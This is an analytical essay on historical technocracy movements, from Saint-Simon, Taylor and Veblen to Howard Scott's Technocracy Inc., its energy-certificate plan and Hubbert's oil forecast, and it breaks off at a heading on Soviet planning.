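# Historical technocracy movements and expert stewardship of transformative technology

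## What technocracy meant and what its advocates promised

Technocracy is government in which technical experts make binding decisions because of their expertise. The word joins the Greek for skill (*tekhnē*) and for rule (*kratos*). Engineers, scientists or economists hold the power that elected politicians, hereditary rulers or owners of capital hold elsewhere. Between 1919 and the 1970s, four large projects tried to give experts something like this position: the American Technocracy movement, Soviet economic planning, the "Open Conspiracy" of the English novelist H. G. Wells, and the systems analysis that developed around the American military after the Second World War.

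People also use the word in a weaker sense, for arrangements in which experts run one function on behalf of a government that keeps the rest. The standard example is a central bank that sets interest rates. Its power is a revocable delegation, meaning that a political authority grants it for a stated purpose and can take it back. The legislature can review the bank's work, change its mandate or abolish it. The two senses are easily confused, so an argument for the weak one can be mistaken for an argument for the strong one. Even if central bankers know more about inflation than voters do and keep prices stable, it doesn't follow that they should also choose between spending on hospitals and spending on warships.

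Under expert stewardship, technical experts hold a technology in trust for everyone and decide how to develop and use it. They control one technology rather than a whole government, though control of atomic energy or advanced AI may also give them much of a government's power.

### Saint-Simon and the administration of things

The idea of technocracy is older than the word, and it is usually traced to *Letters From an Inhabitant*, an 1802 pamphlet by Saint-Simon, a French aristocrat whom the Jacobins had imprisoned during the Revolution. He asked all humanity to pay into a subscription. The money, and the public respect that went with it, would support a "Council of Newton" made up of twenty-one scientists, writers and artists, three from each of seven fields. Everyone could vote, but the method he recommended left the judgement to specialists. To choose the mathematicians, he would ask every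 mathematician he knew to name the three best, and nominate the three with the most votes.

Although he is often cast as technocracy's founder, he did not want these people in office. The rules of the subscription barred anyone elected from holding a government post. He reasoned that new and powerful ideas usually arrive mixed with false ones, and that an inventor who had his way would often apply them before anyone had separated the two. Property owners would therefore keep "temporal" power, and the scientists would have only "spiritual" power, meaning influence over opinion. But the experts could still have had force behind them, since the pamphlet ends with a vision in which God commands everyone to subscribe, and others are to treat a man who refuses "as an animal".

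In his later writings, Saint-Simon shifted his emphasis from scientists to producers. He came to expect the rule of scientists, artists and above all *industriels*, according to *Industrie et régénération sociale* (2016), a history of his followers among the engineers of the École polytechnique in Paris. In a passage reprinted in Chartist's *Henri Saint-Simon*, artists would depict the future and make people want it, scientists would work out the means, and leading industrialists would judge what was practical, with bankers directing the execution. Experts and owners would govern together, an alliance that Veblen would reject a century later.

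The slogan that the government of persons would give way to the administration of things comes from Auguste Comte, not from Saint-Simon, to whom later critics attributed it. *The Administration of Things*, a history of the phrase, traces it to an 1822 essay by Comte, then Saint-Simon's young collaborator. Comte meant that laws that experts had derived from the nature of society would replace the arbitrary will of rulers. Friedrich Engels reworked the phrase in 1878 to describe what would remain of the state once classes had disappeared, and saw no special role for experts in it.

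In a 1958 lecture at Oxford, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin said that "where ends are agreed, the only questions left are those of means", and that experts or machines can settle those. The case for technocracy depends mainly on whether people do agree on ends. Leaving a decision to experts seems sensible when people agree on what they want, but when they disagree, the expert is also choosing among their aims, knowingly or not. Defenders of technocracy can rightly answer that nearly everyone shares some aims, such as enough food and fewer deaths from disease, but whoever sets a budget must still decide how much of one to give up for another.

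### Taylor's hidden output

The American engineer Taylor offered factories and ministries a technique, which Saint-Simon had not. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) argued that management could become a true science with laws of its own, and that the country was losing a large part of its possible output for lack of such a science. He wrote that men in many workplaces deliberately did no more than a third to a half of a proper day's work, because they feared that working faster would put others out of a job and knew that their employers had no idea how long a task ought to take. As an example, he described an energetic labourer he had timed, who walked to work at three to four miles an hour but, while working, returned with his empty wheelbarrow at one mile an hour.

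Taylor's remedy was to study each task, find the best way of doing it and organise the work accordingly. He wrote that the man had been first in the past, but "in the future the system must be first". He claimed that the same principles applied to farms, churches, universities and government departments. He gave no argument for extending them this far, and one is needed because people disagree about what a church or a government department is for, while anyone can count the shoes a factory makes.

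His account of slow working also raises a problem for anyone who plans from measurements. He thought workers did most of it deliberately, to keep employers from learning how fast the work could go. People whose targets depend on what they reveal have a reason to reveal less. An observer with a stopwatch can get around this in a single workshop, but an office that plans for a whole country has to rely largely on what the workshops report.

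### Smyth's word and Veblen's soviet

The word "technocracy" had appeared in the 1890s, but its modern use began with Smyth, an inventor and consulting engineer in Berkeley, California. *Technocracy* (Smyth, 1921) collects a series of his essays, and in the one dated January 1919 he said he had coined the term. He used it to describe how, in his view, the United States had gathered its scientific knowledge, technical talent and manpower under the national government during the war and directed them to one purpose. He wanted to keep this arrangement in peacetime, with a National Council of Scientists at the top and a "technical army" of public servants from which private firms would have to draw their specialists.

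Smyth did not make clear how much power the council would have. In December 1918 he placed it above all other national institutions but gave it the task of advising and instructing. A month later he was calling its members "Managing Directors", apparently without noticing that he had moved from advice to command. He sincerely considered the result industrial democracy, since he opposed control by any class, including skilled workers. But he described no way for the public to overrule or dismiss the council.

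Veblen (1921), the economist who had coined the phrase "conspicuous consumption", made the harder-edged case in *The Engineers and the Price System*, a collection of papers published in the magazine the *Dial* during 1919. The Technocrats later used "price system" to mean any economy that values goods in money. Veblen's argument is clearest in the chapter *The Captains of Finance and the Engineers*. He argues there that modern industry is a single system of interlocking mechanical processes, so a fault in coal or transport lowers output everywhere. In his account, financiers control this system and earn their income from prices, so when technical progress raises capacity, they hold output down to keep prices profitable. They also understand the machinery less and less, so they cannot see how to cut costs instead, and they end up producing less than even their own profit would justify.

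Veblen called this sabotage, a word that then suggested workers damaging machines or deliberately working slowly. According to an essay from Verso Books, he took the labour radicals' own definition, "the conscientious withdrawal of efficiency", and extended it to the ordinary conduct of business. Taylor had blamed the gap between actual and possible output on slow workers and ignorant managers, but Veblen blamed it on owners.

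Veblen argued that the industrial equipment would be useless without the engineers. They were few and thought alike, he wrote, and a strike by well under one per cent of the population could bring down the old order. But being able to stop a system doesn't imply knowing how to run it. An air traffic controller can close an airport without being able to manage an airline. Veblen partly conceded this when he wrote of the engineers that "the best they can do may not be good enough".

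Veblen's closing chapter, *A Memorandum on a Practicable Soviet of Technicians*, sketched what would follow such a strike (a soviet is a council, and the Russian revolution was then two years old). The new order would cancel all corporate securities, ending "absentee ownership", the ownership of productive property by people who do not work with it. A small executive council of resource engineers and spokesmen for transport and distribution, with economists as consultants, would then allocate power, materials and equipment among the main industries. Veblen's plan excluded anyone with business training from responsible posts, on the ground that such people could think only in prices. He did not specify what unit the council would use, in place of prices, to compare a ton of steel for rails with a ton for ploughs.

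He also did not expect any of this to happen soon. The stated purpose of the memorandum was to show that owners had nothing to fear "just yet". He wrote that Americans regarded technicians as over-specialised cranks, and that the technicians more or less agreed. He argued that an engineers' strike would produce only "a transient period of hardship and dissension" unless the population consented and workers in transport and heavy industry actively supported it. Readers in the Depression took the scheme more literally, and the publisher reissued the book in January 1933.

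### Four projects, two of them tried

By then an American movement had taken up Smyth's word. The encyclopedia entry *Technocracy Movement* credits the engineer Howard Scott with reviving it, and *Technocracy and the American dream* (Akin, 1977) dates its popularity to 1932 and 1933. Technocracy with a capital T means this movement. The table compares it with the other three projects.

| Project | Dates | The experts | Method | Power sought | Power obtained |
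|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Technocracy movement | Roots in 1919, public peak in 1932–33 | Engineers around Howard Scott | Accounting for production and consumption in energy instead of money | Direction of the whole North American economy | None |
| Soviet planning | 1921 to 1991 | Engineers, economists and statisticians, chiefly at Gosplan, the state planning agency | Tables that balance the supply of each good against its uses, in physical units | Direction of the whole Soviet economy | Drafting of binding plans, under party leaders who set the goals |
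| Open Conspiracy | From 1928 | Scientists, engineers, managers and other educated volunteers | A public movement to win over capable people across borders | Direction of a world state | None |
| Systems analysis | Late 1940s to the 1970s | Economists, mathematicians and engineers, first at the research institute RAND | Models of the cost and effectiveness of alternative ways to reach an objective | A leading part in choosing weapons, budgets and later social programmes | Strong influence in the Pentagon from 1961, by permission of the Secretary of Defense |

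Only Soviet planning and systems analysis were ever put into practice. The other two produced no results to examine, so they can be judged only on the coherence of the design and the conduct of the movement. Because the Technocrats never won power, there is no evidence that their economy would have worked, though this does not show that it would have failed.

Even the two working cases were not technocracies in the strict sense, because Soviet planners answered to the party leadership and the Pentagon's analysts answered to a politician's appointee. When one of their programmes went wrong, the fault could lie in the experts' methods or in their superiors' politics, and it takes some care to tell which.

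### The promises

The largest promise was abundance. Taylor expected that ending slow working would nearly double the output of each man and machine. Veblen reported that engineers with a free hand could raise output by 300 to 1,200 per cent. He called this an open secret but gave no calculation, and the wide range suggests that nobody had done one. Systems analysts more modestly promised efficiency, meaning more effect for the same money. A fair test of either promise compares the experts' results with what other arrangements achieved in similar conditions, not with Veblen's figures.

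Advocates also promised foresight. "A scientist, my friends, is a man who predicts", Saint-Simon told the poor, citing eclipses, navigation and the chemist who knows which stone will make lime. But he added that scientists could predict only a very small number of things accurately. Planners who must say years ahead how much steel a country will need, or which bomber will be worth having, make a much stronger claim than he did.

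Advocates also promised freedom from private and party interest, and most of technocracy's moral appeal rested on this promise. Smyth contrasted the scramble for wealth with "the greedless scientist", who wants only to know and has no wish to master other people. This fairly describes some scientists, but it is a weak basis for a constitution, since a council with supreme power would attract other kinds of people too. Even experts who want nothing for themselves need an employer. Veblen's own engineers worked for owners, "hired to do their bidding and fired if they do not". This is patron dependence, in which experts rely for their authority, funds or safety on a ruler, agency or company that can withdraw them. It would continue without the owners if the state became the only employer.

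The last promise was that experts would correct their errors by evidence. Saint-Simon claimed that astronomers had once mixed observed facts with imagined ones, had gradually discarded whatever observation did not confirm, and had made no mistakes since. He hoped that the study of society would develop the same way. But social plans are harder to test than eclipse forecasts, which do not affect the eclipse and whose errors are public. A social plan changes what it predicts, takes years to show results, and is often judged by the people who drew it up.

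In technocracy's founding texts, Smyth held up the American war economy as proof of what organised science could do, while Veblen, writing in the same year, said that businessmen had run the mobilisation and called the outcome "an amazing comedy of errors". Veblen admitted that output per worker and machine had still risen appreciably, but attributed this to businessmen having less control than usual over their technicians. Neither man compared plants run by engineers with plants run by business managers, which might have shown who was right.

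## How the American Technocrats won and lost public authority

In 1919 and 1920, a group of engineers, architects and economists in New York formed the Technical Alliance to measure waste in American industry, with Howard Scott as chief engineer. Its prospectus listed seventeen names, including Veblen and Charles Steinmetz, General Electric's most famous engineer. But *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (Adair, 1970) quotes a colleague of Veblen's who said that most of the people on the list had not been consulted, and that Veblen had rebuked the organisers for using his name.

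The Alliance sold some research, mainly to unions. Scott (1965), in *History and Purpose of Technocracy*, recalled a large study for the railway brotherhoods and a smaller one for the radical Industrial Workers of the World. The smaller study traced over 3,000 companies connected with the five big meat packers. Scott also wanted to survey all of American industry. Guido Marx, an engineering professor whom Veblen had invited to New York, thought this would take the staff of a census bureau. Marx also could not believe that Scott was a trained technician. In May 1921, a committee of members reported that Scott had declined to hand over the accounts, and the Alliance broke up with the survey unfinished.

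### The survey at Columbia

The Depression gave Scott a second chance. Two former members of the Alliance rejoined him, along with M. King Hubbert, a young geophysicist. Walter Rautenstrauch, head of industrial engineering at Columbia University, found them space there, and an architects' relief committee supplied twenty to thirty unemployed draughtsmen. The group, soon known as the Committee on Technocracy, planned about 3,000 charts, one for each major commodity. Each would plot output, employment, working hours and energy use over a century.

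Scott argued from the charts that machines were steadily reducing the hours of work needed to produce each ton of steel or bushel of wheat. Most people relied on wages to buy goods, so they would lose purchasing power as those hours disappeared. Business could cover the gap for a while by creating debt, but debt was growing faster than production, and he concluded that the price system would eventually fail.

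He presented the first findings to the American Statistical Association in June 1932. In August, the *New York Times* reported the group's forecast that unemployment would rise to a maximum and bring the system down. The group also said that its charts up to 1920 had already pointed to a depression in 1930. The claim impressed many people, but the group made it almost three years after the 1929 crash.

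Outsiders had little chance to check any of this. The group had finished about 150 charts by August. In December, Time found charts for about 50 industries ready for display, and heard talk of 300 more that were too significant to reveal. When the business analyst Roger Babson called Technocracy "bunk and nonsense", Rautenstrauch replied in a newspaper report headed *A Fact Laboratory* that Babson had not informed himself about the data, but the group had published very little of it. In January 1933, Scott was still hoping to publish the "first definite reports" in the near future, so the forecast of collapse had come before the evidence for it.

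### The craze and the Hotel Pierre

Technocracy was a popular craze for a few weeks that winter. One Californian publisher reported selling 10,000 copies of a pamphlet in two days and another 40,000 in two weeks. Time's *Science* column noted a new dance named after it and a shop holding a "Pre-Technocracy Clearance Sale". As the idea spread, the promises made for it grew. The cover of The Technocrats' Magazine (1933), which Scott's group may not have authorised, presented a choice between thirty million out of work and an income of $20,000 a year for every family.

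Reporters then began to look into Scott's past. He had let people believe he was a widely experienced engineer, and former colleagues in the Alliance had thought he held a doctorate from a German technical university. Time reported that he had worked in a cement gang at a wartime nitrates project at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, had failed to deliver a furnace he said he could build, and had later run a small business selling paint and floor polish. According to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*, a government investigation after the war had charged him with "gross waste, inefficiency, and shoddy workmanship". Scott could have been right about steel without a degree, but his credentials mattered much more while the charts were unpublished and the public could not check his work.

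On 13 January 1933, Scott spoke to about 400 bankers, industrialists, economists and artists at the Hotel Pierre in New York, and to the country by radio. Listeners described him as halting and sometimes inarticulate. People were asking how Technocracy would take power, but Scott said it had "no theory of the assumption of power" and merely observed the direction of events. He refused to answer questions afterwards.

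In eleven days, Scott lost any claim to speak for engineers, his association with Columbia and his best-qualified colleagues. The American Engineering Council, which represented the profession's main societies, called Technocracy the "cleverest pseudo-scientific hoax yet perpetrated". On 18 January, Columbia's president denied any academic connection with it. Six days later, the press reported that Rautenstrauch and three other leading members had resigned, saying that they disagreed with some of Scott's statements.

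The speech certainly hastened Technocracy's fall, and the Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0* reports the common view that it was the cause. But the press had turned against the movement earlier. Adair reproduces the sociologist Henry Elsner's count of articles that took sides. From Christmas to 14 January, the *New York Times* ran 10 in favour of Technocracy and 17 against. In the next two weeks, it ran 8 in favour and 21 against.

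### Grey suits and a date for the end

The movement outlived the craze as two rival organisations. The Continental Committee on Technocracy, which the writer Harold Loeb came to direct, wanted reform through ordinary politics. Loeb saw no need to change the system of government and would have given the job to a department under elected politicians, who could take it back. Scott's Technocracy Inc. meant to train a disciplined body that could run the continent's industry once the price system collapsed. Loeb's committee gradually allied with other reform groups and dissolved, while Scott's organisation survived for decades.

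Nobody can verify how many people joined the Continental Committee or Technocracy Inc. *Technocrats Today*, a newspaper item from 1933, reports the Continental Committee's claim of 250,000 members, which Adair considers clearly inflated. Technocracy Inc. kept its numbers secret even from its members. Its Vancouver section announced that membership had grown by 461 per cent in a year but didn't give the starting figure. Judging by the number of branches and journals, Adair puts Technocracy Inc.'s peak between 1938 and 1940, long after most newspapers had lost interest.

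By then, Technocracy Inc. had a salute and an emblem called the Monad. After Scott toured the continent in 1937 in a grey suit and a grey car, members began to adopt grey suits and cars themselves. That September, the organisation's Vancouver journal said that only about three per cent of North Americans had the brains and training to become Technocrats. Scott had at first asked people to trust measurements, but the organisation now asked them to trust its leader and the natural superiority of its members.

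The movement's forecasts of collapse kept shifting. Scott had first suggested that the price system could not last beyond 1940. In May 1935, the Vancouver journal brought the date forward to 1937 and assured members that Scott "does not guess at things. He knows." The following year, the movement quietly went back to predicting a collapse before 1940. It had no procedure for counting a missed date against the theory.

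### Checking the figures

The Technocrats' best-known numbers compared the labour needed to make a product at two dates. Time's *Science* column printed several of them in 1932. It reported that steelmakers used 600 million man-hours to produce 11 million tons in 1900, and 770 million to produce 58 million tons in 1929. It then gave the labour per ton as 70 hours in 1900 and 13 in 1929. But the 1900 totals work out to about 55 hours per ton, so labour per ton had fallen to about a quarter of its 1900 level, not to less than a fifth.

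That is still a huge improvement, and the Technocrats were right to draw attention to it, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. By their own figures, the total hours worked in steel rose by 28 per cent over those three decades, because output grew faster than labour per ton fell. Whether machines reduce employment in an industry depends on how much more people buy as the product gets cheaper, which a chart of hours per ton doesn't show.

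Another favourite example was a light-bulb machine said to replace 10,000 men. The earlier article gave its output as 540 bulbs a minute. By December, Time gave the figure as 442, but the number of men was still 10,000. At that rate, men working the same hours as the machine would each have taken about 23 minutes to make a bulb, which seems very slow. The machines were real, and later ones made more than 1,000 bulbs a minute, but nobody seems to have calculated how many men they replaced.

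Scott's mathematics was weaker still. At the Hotel Pierre, he said that over the past century the American population had grown as the square of time and available energy as its eighth power. If both claims are true and count time from the same date, energy must have grown as the fourth power of population. He had just said that population had risen tenfold, so energy should have risen 10,000-fold, but his own figure for the rise in energy consumption was 353-fold.

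He also made one specific forecast, which proved wrong. He called it "conservative" to expect 20 million unemployed within eighteen months, by July 1934, if trends continued, and he saw no chance of their abating. Estimates for March 1933, near the bottom of the Depression, range from 13.6 to 16 million. Even with people on work relief counted as unemployed, the government's later figures average about 12.8 million for 1933 and 11.3 million for 1934. By 1944, the enormous demand of the war had reduced unemployment to about one per cent.

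A more modest claim was much more accurate. In 1932, the group said that if factories returned to their 1929 output, half of the 12 to 14 million unemployed would still have no work. Industrial production regained its 1929 level in 1937, when unemployment averaged about 7.7 million. This is close to what the Technocrats expected, though some people must have been unemployed because the labour force had grown by almost five million since 1929. The Technocrats were right that output could recover well before jobs did, but they went on to predict that the problem would keep getting worse until the system broke.

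### How much more could America have produced?

The promise of abundance is harder to test, because it concerns output that never existed. Time reported the group's claim that each worker would need to work only 660 hours a year, or under 13 hours a week. Loeb was a little more cautious and promised about 16 hours a week.

In 1934 the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, estimated industry by industry how much existing plants could have produced with the methods and working customs of the time. It concluded that the economy had run at about 80 per cent of capacity in 1929. Since some bottlenecks were unavoidable, it thought 95 per cent was attainable, which would have raised output by 19 per cent. Shared among all families with incomes up to $5,000, the gain came to $608 each. This would have mattered a great deal in a country where more than 16 million families had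 less than $2,000 a year, but it is nowhere near $20,000. Brookings also found that there would have been barely enough workers to run the plants at full capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines had already made most labour unnecessary.

Loeb thought much more was possible. In 1934, he and his committee obtained federal money for a National Survey of Potential Product Capacity, which New York's housing authority took over. Loeb's survey was more optimistic than the Brookings study, largely because it estimated what the country could produce if resources, equipment and technical knowledge were the only limits, while Brookings had taken existing business practice mostly as given.

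*America's Capacity to Produce* (Burns, 1954), a review first published in 1936, implies that there is no single answer to which of them was right. Arthur Burns, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, argued that capacity to produce is an economic quantity, not a technological one. People want to maximise the satisfaction they get from goods, not the tonnage, and the same steel and labour can go to uses of very different urgency. He imagined a country where births rise sharply, deaths fall, and both the old coffin factories and the newly built pram factories stand half idle. An engineer would record waste, but the country may be better off than if both had kept running at full capacity on their old products.

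Burns also showed that the engineers' supposedly technical estimates depended on prices. Ice cream production is seasonal, for example, but it might not be if a soda cost $2 in summer and 2 cents in winter. Whether a night shift is "practical" depends on wages. He added that an estimate of spare capacity means little without an explanation of how anyone would use that capacity.

His objection is a bigger problem for the Technocrats than for Brookings, because they wanted to abolish the prices on which such estimates implicitly depend. But it doesn't prove that 19 per cent was too high. Burns thought the study's assumptions were in some ways too restrictive, and that a better allocation of resources might have allowed more output than Brookings calculated.

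The Technocrats deserve some credit for saying loudly, in the worst winter of the Depression, that factories were standing idle while people went without, and that mechanisation might leave many workers behind. Respectable economists took up the first problem soon afterwards. Scott's former associates also found work in Washington. By Scott's account, Leon Henderson became the federal price administrator and Leland Olds a power regulator. Scott saw this as Roosevelt's attempt to benefit from Technocracy's glamour, though both men were capable enough for the government to have wanted them anyway.

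Most working engineers stayed away from Technocracy. Time put the number of engineers and technical experts in the country at 300,000 and repeated a news agency's claim that Technocracy had secretly enlisted about 2,000 engineers and scientists, which would be less than one per cent. Adair found that Technocracy Inc. later failed to recruit or keep the technicians it needed for its plan. It would be unfair to treat Scott's failure as the profession's, because its main council had condemned him within days.

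### Hubbert's oil forecast

Hubbert helped found Technocracy Inc. and then made his career as a geologist, much of it at Shell. In 1956, he forecast annual American oil production with a curve that rose from zero to a peak and fell back to zero. The area under the curve had to equal all the oil the country would ever produce. If that total was 150 billion barrels, production would peak around 1965, and if it was 200 billion, around 1970.

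Many in the industry dismissed Hubbert's forecast, but oil production peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day and had fallen to about 5 million by 2008. Hubbert was forecasting the output of one product, which companies measured every year. He stated his assumptions, gave a date for each, and left others to check the result. Scott had done none of this for the economy as a whole.

Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing and began to extract oil from shale. American production passed its 1970 peak in 2018 and was above 13 million barrels a day by 2024. Hubbert's world forecast had already failed. He expected production to peak around 2000 at roughly half of what the world produced that year. He had treated recoverable oil as a fixed physical stock, but the amount worth recovering depends on price and available technology. Burns had made the same point about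 productive capacity twenty years before Hubbert's forecast.

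## How energy certificates were meant to replace money

Scott's organisation, Technocracy Incorporated, published its plan for an economy without money in the *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), a textbook in 22 lessons. The book names no authors, though Hubbert usually gets the credit for much of it. Most of the lessons cover physics, biology, minerals and the faults of the price system. Lesson 21, *The Design*, describes what would replace that system.

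### From the energy budget to the shop counter

A body called the Continental Control would run the economy of North America. It would first decide how much energy the continent could use over the next two years, expressed, for example, in millions of tons of coal. The Technocrats chose two years because a full industrial cycle, including the growth of crops such as Cuban sugar cane, took somewhat longer than a year.

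The Control would then deduct the energy needed for new factories, roads, houses and hospitals, and for public services such as schools and local transport. It would divide the rest equally among all adults, men and women alike, who would receive this income for life. The lesson gives the example of 100,000 kilocalories per person per day, roughly the heat in 14 kilograms of coal. For comparison, an earlier lesson, *Mineral Resources*, puts American energy use for all purposes in 1929 at 153,000 kilocalories per person per day.

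People would receive this income as energy certificates, and goods would be priced by the energy used to make them. For a shoe, planners would divide all the energy a shoe factory used in a given period by the number of shoes it made. *The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938), a pamphlet for the movement, explained that the calculation left out the workers' own exertion because human energy came to less than 2 per cent of the total.

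A certificate resembled a blank cheque that only one person could use. The buyer would sign it and hand it to the shop, which would mark it with the item and its energy cost. Fezer's specimen belongs to a man born in the St Louis area and living around Cleveland. He is number 11 of the 22 blowing-engine operators in a blast furnace department. At 21:05 on the 205th day of the year, he bought a pair of men's shoes, size 11E, for 23 units of energy, which reduced his balance from 13,090 units to 13,067.

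The cancelled certificates would go to a central office, which would tabulate consumption every day by commodity, sex, region, occupation and age group. The Technocrats compared the result to the instrument panel of a power station. If one size of shoe was selling fast, the planners would know within days and could make more. Fezer added that, "if necessary", the authorities could trace a person's movements across the continent from his purchases.

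Certificates would expire at the end of the two years. The Technocrats argued that if a government issued $200 billion to buy a year's goods, people might save some of it, leaving goods unsold and slowing factories down. The savers might then spend the money in a later year, when nobody had planned for it. With expiring certificates, if the budget allowed for four billion tons of coal and people used only three billion, the rest would stay in the ground. Nobody would need to save for old age, because the income would never stop.

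The Technocrats wanted to ban trading certificates or giving them away because they feared that, if certificates could change hands like money, people who were very good at getting them from others would eventually buy control of the whole system. A certificate that only its owner could use, and that the shop cancelled, would prevent this. But people could still swap the goods they bought. A non-smoker could buy cigarettes and exchange them for a neighbour's shirts at whatever rate the two agreed, so private prices would probably reappear wherever the official ones were far from what people were willing to give.

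### Ninety Sequences and one Director

Each industry or public service would form a Functional Sequence, a single organisation covering the whole continent. Transport, textiles, education and public health would each be one. An early version of the plan had about 90 of them. Five special bodies would also handle research, the armed forces, foreign relations, regional coordination and "social relations", which meant the courts. The heads of all these organisations would make up the Continental Control, a body of about 100 members.

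None of these officials would be popularly elected. Superiors would appoint their subordinates all the way up. When a Sequence needed a new head, its next most senior officers would nominate candidates from their own ranks, and the Control would choose one. The Control would also choose the Continental Director from among its members. He would serve until retirement unless two thirds of the Control voted to remove him, and vetoing his decisions would take the same majority. In a Control of 100, 34 supporters would be enough to block either. Because the Control would also fill its own vacancies, a faction that came to dominate it could keep choosing successors who agreed with it.

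A citizen with a complaint would have had little recourse. The police would have come under the discipline of the armed forces, and the social relations body would have settled disputes by "impersonal and scientific methods", without juries or opposing lawyers.

The Technocrats modelled their design on the Bell telephone system, where about 300,000 people kept the network running day and night. Bell's engineers were appointed rather than elected, and they chose between circuits by experiment. These methods suited Bell because its engineers had an agreed aim and millions of subscribers could tell whether they were meeting it. A whole continent has no such agreed aim, and the Technocrats' design gave nobody outside the organisation the power to judge it.

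Fezer thought that shopping would replace elections, since the administration could continually learn from the certificates what people wanted. Purchases would show which of the shoes in the shops people preferred, but people could not use them to express a view on roads, factories or the army, because the Control would deduct the energy for these before issuing any certificates.

### Two saucepans at the same price

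Energy accounting works well for some decisions. *Lesson 22* compares three car tyres. The first takes 100 units of energy to make and lasts 20,000 miles, the second takes 120 and lasts 30,000, and the third takes 600 and lasts 100,000. They use 5, 4 and 6 units per thousand miles, so the second is best, although the third lasts longest. This is a sensible way to choose a tyre as long as energy is the only input that matters.

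Suppose instead that an enamelled saucepan and a stainless steel one each take 50 units of energy to make. The steel one also needs 0.2 kilograms of chromium, and the planners have only 200 kilograms for saucepans, enough for 1,000. At 50 units each, 3,000 people want the steel one. Two thousand of them will not get one, even if the factory has plenty of energy to spare.

The planners could hand out the steel pans by queue, lottery or permit, or they could raise the price until only 1,000 people still wanted one. If that price was 80 units, the extra 30 would be a charge for chromium of 150 units per kilogram. The price would still be in units of energy, but it would no longer equal the energy used to make the pan. Mathematicians later learned to calculate such charges, called shadow prices. Economists had already been arguing over whether planners could find them without markets, a central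 question in the socialist calculation debate.

Factories would need the same charge. Suppose a kilogram of chromium saves 40 units of energy in making bearings and 400 in making valves. If each factory separately minimized the energy needed to make its product, both would use chromium. If there is only enough for one, it should go to the valves, but the planners can't tell this from the energy needed to make a valve or a bearing. They have to compare how much energy the chromium would save in each use.

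The same thing happens with rare skills. A violin maker might spend 25 days on one instrument. Even if the planners counted all his food, at 3,000 kilocalories a day, it would add only 75,000 kilocalories to the price. The violin would then cost about a day's income, plus a little for wood and heating, and people might order more violins than he could make in his lifetime.

Critics made this objection at the time. The Marxist writer Paul Temple (1944), in *Technocracy: A Totalitarian Fantasy*, pointed out that output also depends on suitable machinery, raw materials and types of labour. He argued that planners would have to adjust prices to match demand to supply, and that fixed energy prices would hinder them. The sociologist Max Weber had raised a related problem in a 1909 critique of the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who thought that culture advanced as people used energy more efficiently.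 According to Martinez-Alier (1986), in *Energy-related Issues in Early Economic Literature*, Weber replied that weaving cloth by hand took less energy than weaving it by machine, although machine weaving was presumably the advance. Even Frederick Soddy, a Nobel laureate in chemistry whose work the Technocrats recommended to their readers, spoke against energy certificates in 1933.

Energy accounts can still provide information that prices don't. Martinez-Alier notes that researchers who measured the energy going into modern farming found that its energy productivity had fallen, because farms used so much fuel. This finding matters if oil is priced without regard for future generations. But he doesn't think energy should become the test of efficiency, since people value food for its protein, vitamins or the pleasure of eating it.

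### Would abundance solve the problem?

The Technocrats replied that scarcity was disappearing, and that values based on it would disappear too. Fezer pointed out that nobody trades or mortgages air, because there is enough for everyone, and he thought technology could make any other necessity equally plentiful. He admitted that the certificates would not suit a society where goods were still scarce.

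Temple saw a difficulty with this. Certificates are a form of rationing, and nobody needs to ration bread once there is enough for everyone. For the certificates to have a purpose, the Technocrats needed a world in which everything except energy was plentiful.

The minerals lesson in the Technocrats' own textbook reports that the United States largely lacked manganese, chromite, nickel and vanadium, which modern high-speed machinery required, and that high-grade copper ore would run short. The Technocrats answered that the continent was almost independent in minerals, and one of the movement's articles, *North American Mineral Resources*, made a similar claim for everything north of the Equator. But a continent can mine all the chromium it uses and still not have enough for everything people would like to make from it. *Lesson 22* rules out metal houses because 50 million homes would take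 chromium and other rare metals that industry needed for alloys. The decision was sound, but the Technocrats based it on the supply of chromium rather than the energy needed to build a house.

They also argued that people can consume only so much. People sleep for a third of the day, so an equal income could easily be more than anyone would find it convenient to spend. In *Energy Accounting*, a later restatement of the theory, Lescure accepts that wants may be infinite but says that the body limits how far anyone can satisfy them. He also concedes that nobody has ever properly tried the system.

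The argument is plausible for bread and shoes but much weaker for long journeys, large houses by the sea or seats at a famous singer's concert. Even someone who can eat only three meals a day can use a great deal of energy on travel, such as a flight across an ocean. Martinez-Alier observes that energy use varies far more among people than among the members of any other species.

Skilled work would probably have become scarcer under the plan. People were to work four hours a day, 165 days a year, from the age of 25 to 45. That comes to 13,200 hours, or less than seven years at 2,000 hours a year. A surgeon would have had to retire at 45 even if patients were still waiting.

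The Technocrats' own rules for cars included a price that was not an energy cost. Nobody would own a car, but anyone could borrow one from a public garage. If the average car covered 240 miles in 24 hours, someone who kept one for a day and drove only 30 miles would have to pay for 240. Charging for the other 210 miles was reasonable, because nobody else could use the car while it was parked, but it was a charge for keeping something scarce, like the extra 30 units on the steel saucepan.

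### Choices about values

Measurement alone cannot settle how to divide the energy budget. If the continent used 153,000 kilocalories per person per day, as the United States did in 1929, deducting a third for investment and public services would leave 102,000, and deducting half would leave 76,500. Engineers can estimate how much a new power station will produce, but they have no special knowledge of how much people should give up now so that their grandchildren can live better.

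The Technocrats expected to scrap and replace all the buildings and equipment on the continent, and thought it quite likely that New York would be mined for its metal. They accepted that people might have to work six or eight hours a day during the rebuilding. Those people might reasonably have preferred to keep some of the old buildings and work shorter hours.

*Lesson 22* settles many smaller questions in the same way. There would be one basic car design, with variations for different uses, and a few basic house designs that included the furniture. Men's clothing would come in a few stable styles, so that factories could make overcoats all year round. These measures would have saved energy and labour, and some people would have welcomed them. But others like choosing their own furniture, and an energy account can't show how much they would mind losing that choice.

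The plan also abolished the weekend. Workers would belong to seven groups, each with four days on and three days off in a different sequence, so that factories and beaches would be equally busy every day. A husband and wife could ask to be in the same group. But four sevenths of the workforce would be at work on any day, making it hard to hold a church service or family wedding that everyone could attend. The Technocrats dismissed the week because, unlike the day and the year, it had no astronomical significance.

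The *Technocracy Study Course* calls it "irrelevant" which goal individuals might prefer, because nobody could stop the trend towards mechanisation and central control. Yet the same lesson lists as an advantage that the general standard of living could "be arbitrarily set", a choice that would fall to the hundred or so members of the Control.

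## How Soviet planners balanced an economy in physical units

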